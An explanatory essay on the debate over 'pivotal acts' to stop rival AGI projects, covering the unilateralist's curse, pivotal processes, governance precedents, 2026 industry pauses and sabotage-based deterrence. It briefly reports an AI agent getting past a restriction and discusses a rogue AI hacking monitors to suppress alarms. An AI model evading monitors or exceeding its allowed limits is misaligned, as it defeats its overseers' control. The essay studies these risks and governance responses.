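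Critch had heard the argument for forcible shutdown from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of them meant it. Others said they were joking, but he worried that ambiguous jokes would frighten outsiders as AI grew more powerful. He accepted that if the world lets every AGI project continue, one will probably cause human extinction, but he denied that the first developer of AGI must therefore stop the others. He argued that well before AGI, a company would have surprising capabilities that it could show to neutral, influential people who had not believed in them, and those people could help bring in regulation. He also said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour forcible shutdown.

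One commenter proposed a compromise in which a group develops safe AGI, asks governments to act, and shuts the other projects down itself only if they refuse. The commenter noted that the group would have to decide when governments had failed, and might calculate that it should act very early, which would make the backup its main plan. The commenter also noted that a group that used AGI to lobby governments might end up running them. Another problem, beyond Critch's worries, is that competitors would hardly feel safer just because the plan to disable them was a backup.

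### Are the costs worth paying?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accepted that intending a unilateral act would cause problems, but complained that Critch had only listed them. For Wentworth, the question was whether aiming for a unilateral act reduces the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint one. He thought it did, because a single group could succeed far more easily than all the major governments together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that must precede it. Wentworth replied that he had allowed for those intentions and still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude".

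That is a very strong claim, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of a hundred. Even if a group acting alone were certain to succeed, joint action would have at most a 1 per cent chance. Wentworth gave no estimate to support a gap of this size.

His demand for a comparison is fair, though, and it can be put in a simple formula. Let s be humanity's chance of survival if nobody plans a pivotal act, and t its chance if somebody does but the act never succeeds. By Critch's argument, t is lower than s. If the act succeeds with probability p and success guarantees survival, the plan improves humanity's chances only if

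p > (s − t) / (1 − t).

Suppose that s is 50 per cent and that the fear and racing lower it to 45. The plan then needs about a 9 per cent chance of success to break even. For a pessimist who puts s at 5 per cent and t at 4.5, about half a per cent is enough. The damage done by the intention, like the backlash after the act, therefore matters much more to people who are fairly hopeful about the world as it is. A group that never gets near AGI also suffers this damage, with no prospect of the benefit.

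### A norm for people who never planned it

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he suggested a norm that people who happen to be able to carry one out should do so if they care about the world. Their ability would be evidence that other developers were close behind and that regulation had failed, since it had not stopped them.

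Alexander didn't think this norm would speed up the race, because bad people would seize power with or without it, and good people should be equally happy for any other good person to win. But rivals rarely agree on who is good, as the email about Hassabis and Musk shows. If the norm became well known, every competitor would also have to assume that the leader might follow it.

Bensinger thought AGI companies should take the possibility more seriously, and earlier, than Alexander thought they should. He compared it to nuclear deterrence, an extreme strategy that governments adopted because nuclear weapons had put them in an extreme position. He thought the responsible course was for the major players to analyse the situation together, even if the answer sounded weird.

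Alexander worried mainly that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned. He thought the team could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting, and he asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in weighing the two.

### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem with unilateral action in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several parties can each do something that affects everybody, and each relies on its own imperfect judgement, the one that acts will tend to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. The act therefore happens too often, even if every party means well and none is individually biased.

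Suppose five companies could each carry out a pivotal act, and each has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging whether the act would do good. The table assumes their errors are independent.

| Rule | A harmful act goes ahead | A beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any company may act alone | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

A company that acts alone is thus far more dangerous than one would expect from its own 20 per cent error rate. Requiring a simple majority removes most of the danger and blocks few beneficial acts. Requiring unanimity blocks two-thirds of them, so critics of joint action have a point if the only alternative to acting alone is to wait for every government to agree.

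Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position share their evidence, allow for the likelihood that they are the most optimistic, or defer to the group. They admit that the historical record doesn't clearly support this advice, since dissidents acting alone have brought about a good deal of progress. A company that took the advice would ask why four others with the same power had held back. It would learn much from their restraint only if they had judged for themselves whether to act, and not if all four were ignoring the danger because AGI was making them rich, which is roughly how Yudkowsky sees the industry.

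The unilateralist's curse would be weaker if only one company could act, which might be the case for a while after the first company builds AGI. But that company may have less time than it thinks, and nobody can know in advance which company it will be. Any number of companies can plan a pivotal act, and the most confident are the most likely to do so.

### Many acts instead of one

In June 2022, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still wanted humanity to make a large change of course, but he wanted many institutions to bring it about together, which he called a pivotal process.

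His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters is ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. The result would be the same either way, but this would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions.

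Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no act powerful enough to stop every other AGI is safe merely because the AI behind it is weak. He takes this as a reason not to let any single party attempt one. He thinks a joint process can change the world piece by piece, without alarming everyone or requiring a company full of people who think like "villains". The word comes from Wentworth, who advises people to think of themselves as villains because he believes popular ideas of heroism make them stupid. Critch admits that a joint process requires solving a great many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed.

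Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left out how it would work. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said it sounded like a global dictatorship and asked whether it would use drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. He said people can't judge whether Critch has "a less scary proposal" until he makes "a less vague one".

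Other comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* show how much Critch had left open. One reader argued that computers would have to do most of the monitoring for rogue AI, since people couldn't check so much activity. To recognise something nobody yet knows how to detect, those computers would need huge amounts of data and complicated, regularly updated software, so a clever AI could probably hack them and stop them from raising the alarm. A commenter who knew about hardware security replied that engineers can make a simple system almost impossible to hack if it does one fixed job and accepts very little outside input. But that commenter couldn't say what a detector of rogue AI would look for, or how it would tell an AI from a human hacker or an intelligence agency. The commenter also thought the emitters would amount to small missiles, so a false alarm could mean firing one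 at an innocent data centre, possibly in another country.

Yudkowsky is right that this process would need coercion somewhere, but a coercive system run by many governments is not necessarily as bad as the same system run by one company. People accept that police can break down their door, provided they know the law and can complain to a judge, but they would not accept a neighbour doing it. Van Merwijk's prediction depends on this difference, because he expects scientists to condemn a group that nobody had authorised, and a joint process would involve no such group.

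### Should people stop talking about pivotal acts?

Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but objected to stigmatising pivotal acts. In his view, even someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want others to discuss it openly, because a taboo would leave humanity unprepared if it did need one. A company that had never been able to think about the problem in public might also rush into a bad plan at the last minute.

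Bensinger distinguished between making a single project safer and making the world safer. During the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators restricted tests, which prevented harm from faulty ones, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A committee could likewise keep a careful AGI project from causing a disaster but slow it down so much that a careless project causes one. Bensinger expected careful developers to be behind already, so he was reluctant to add to their hurdles. He also worried that flaws would be harder to notice in a plan with many steps and participants.

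An opposing commenter replied that the idea of a pivotal act makes people overlook gradual improvements, such as measures that would each year persuade a fifth of AI developers to take safety seriously. The commenter gave a planned pivotal act about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same odds.

Critch could accept most of what Bensinger says about discussion. People can study a dangerous option without adopting it, as governments do with nuclear war. The damage Critch describes comes mainly from AGI companies that intend to carry out a pivotal act, and a think tank that analyses the option has no AGI for anyone to fear. Bensinger's case for speed is harder to answer, because if careful developers really are a few months behind, a joint process that takes years will come too late for them.

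### Gain-of-function research

The main dispute was whether governments can act together at all. Wentworth's counterexample was gain-of-function research, in which virologists make viruses more dangerous or more infectious to study them. People had plenty of ideas for regulating it, and scientists had already shown how frightening it could be, yet nobody had banned it. He asked why a demonstration of AI's powers would do any better. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before attempting something much harder.

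Wentworth thought AI was the harder case because people know what a plague is, while many dangers of AI are difficult to see, and because AI has a giant industry behind it and virology doesn't. Another commenter thought governments might take AI more seriously, because a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a state would threaten them directly. Someone replied that Covid-19 had also put plenty of strain on governments.

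The record since then is mixed. The United States had already paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, but it lifted the pause three years later. Florida banned research that makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight he considered weak. He also suspended federally funded work of this kind at home until officials wrote a new policy, and the National Institutes of Health halted dozens of projects that summer. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the policy.

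The world's largest funder did act, about five years after Covid-19 began. But its order covered federal money and only called for proposals on privately funded laboratories, and there is still no worldwide ban. The same approach would have little effect on AI, since companies pay for the most advanced systems themselves.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, though, whereas AI companies have none for AGI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, so it gave the countries that complied very little protection. AI is probably easier to inspect than biology, since training the most advanced systems requires large data centres and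 specialised chips, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

Wentworth later wrote that he should lose at least some credit for his prediction, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development over the preceding year. He didn't think he should lose much, since there was no ban and none seemed likely. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but didn't oblige them to stop developing it.

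### What companies and governments did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration Critch had hoped for, though OpenAI gave it unintentionally. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of OpenAI's agents got past another restriction, the company said it would halt all other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model.

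Leading companies did stop profitable work, which a sceptic in 2022 could reasonably have doubted they would ever do. But each company was dealing mainly with its own failures, and none had made its pause depend on anybody else's. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI intended to resume training once it was confident in its safeguards. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A careful company will find it hard to stay paused if it can't rely on its rivals. This is an argument for a joint process, but also evidence that one is far away.

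Dario Amodei proposed in September that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of their progress and seek worldwide cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Coordination, which matters most for a pivotal process, remained a proposal. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

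On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it does not limit what the companies may build. The same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

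A few days earlier, the United States had announced that it and China would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue about superintelligence. China confirmed the dialogue under a plainer name, and the next exchange was due by November. This is a sensible start, because rivals need a way to tell an accident from an attack before they can enforce limits together. But the two governments haven't agreed to restrict AGI or inspect each other's data centres.

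None of these steps would stop a reckless developer tomorrow, but they make Wentworth's gap of several orders of magnitude look much too wide. A gap that large requires joint action to have almost no chance, and the two governments that matter most are now talking about the subject. It seems defensible to give them perhaps a 5 or 10 per cent chance of reaching binding limits in time. Those odds are worrying, but nobody has shown that a private group would have a better chance of aligning an AGI and disarming the world. Yudkowsky, who called Critch's hopes a fairy tale in 2022, now campaigns for a treaty.

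### States that threaten sabotage

Governments could also stop one another without agreeing. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none tries.

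A threatened state would begin with spying and covert interference. If these failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think large AI projects are so easy to disrupt that states already live under something like this arrangement. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other clearly which actions would provoke a response, and by keeping data centres away from cities.

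A company that planned a private pivotal act might provoke a military attack by its intention alone. Critch makes the same argument about fear but applies it to competitors rather than armies.

The scheme is less convincing as a way of ending the acute risk period. It prevents an AGI only if rivals notice the project in time, and American intelligence failed to predict when the Soviet Union would test its first bomb. Nuclear deterrence works against a launch that everyone would recognise, but states may not agree on which training run is critical, and a state that expects to lose the race could be tempted to strike early. At best, mutual threats would only give states time to reach an agreement, because they would all keep their chips and continue working just below the level that would provoke an attack.

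### Would state backing spare alignment research the blame?

The physicists of 1945 kept their standing partly because a government took responsibility for the bomb. A later case suggests that this protection still works. Most people blamed the Stuxnet worm on the United States and Israel, and computer security flourished as a field afterwards.

American controls on chip exports are closer to a pivotal act. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, without Chinese consent and with the stated aim of holding back military uses of AI. The Chinese government was furious, but Chinese scientists went on discussing AI risk with Western colleagues, and in 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined several of them in calling for more safety research. They evidently didn't regard alignment research as an American trick. However, the controls only slowed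 China's AI developers, and the United States justified them by national security rather than by the danger of extinction. If American alignment researchers had asked for the controls as a way to save the world, their Chinese colleagues might have been less willing to keep talking to them.

State backing has its own danger. If one country disarmed the rest, scientists elsewhere would have a national reason to resent it, and their governments could forbid them to cooperate. The result might resemble the scientific split after 1914. Alignment research would keep its reputation at home but lose many of its best foreign contributors.

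The size of the coalition therefore matters more than whether it includes a state. In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, because a long enough international moratorium would count as one. Limited AI systems could strengthen the moratorium, for instance by improving computer security or chip monitoring. An opponent replied that any act relying on superhuman enforcement tools would in practice be unilateral. It would surprise nearly everyone with power, destroy trust and probably raise the risk to humanity, even if it delayed AGI. Both could be right about different acts. A moratorium that governments negotiate in public would surprise nobody, while a secret operation by three allied governments would feel much the same to outsiders as a private one.

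A negotiated moratorium would still have opponents. Machine learning researchers would lose projects, and some would complain that talk of extinction had given governments an excuse to monitor everyone's computers. Alignment research could well take part of the blame. But opponents of the moratorium could go to court, vote or lobby for changes, and they would have no culprit to boycott. Governments could also compensate people who lost their work and license chips for alignment research so that outsiders could keep contributing.
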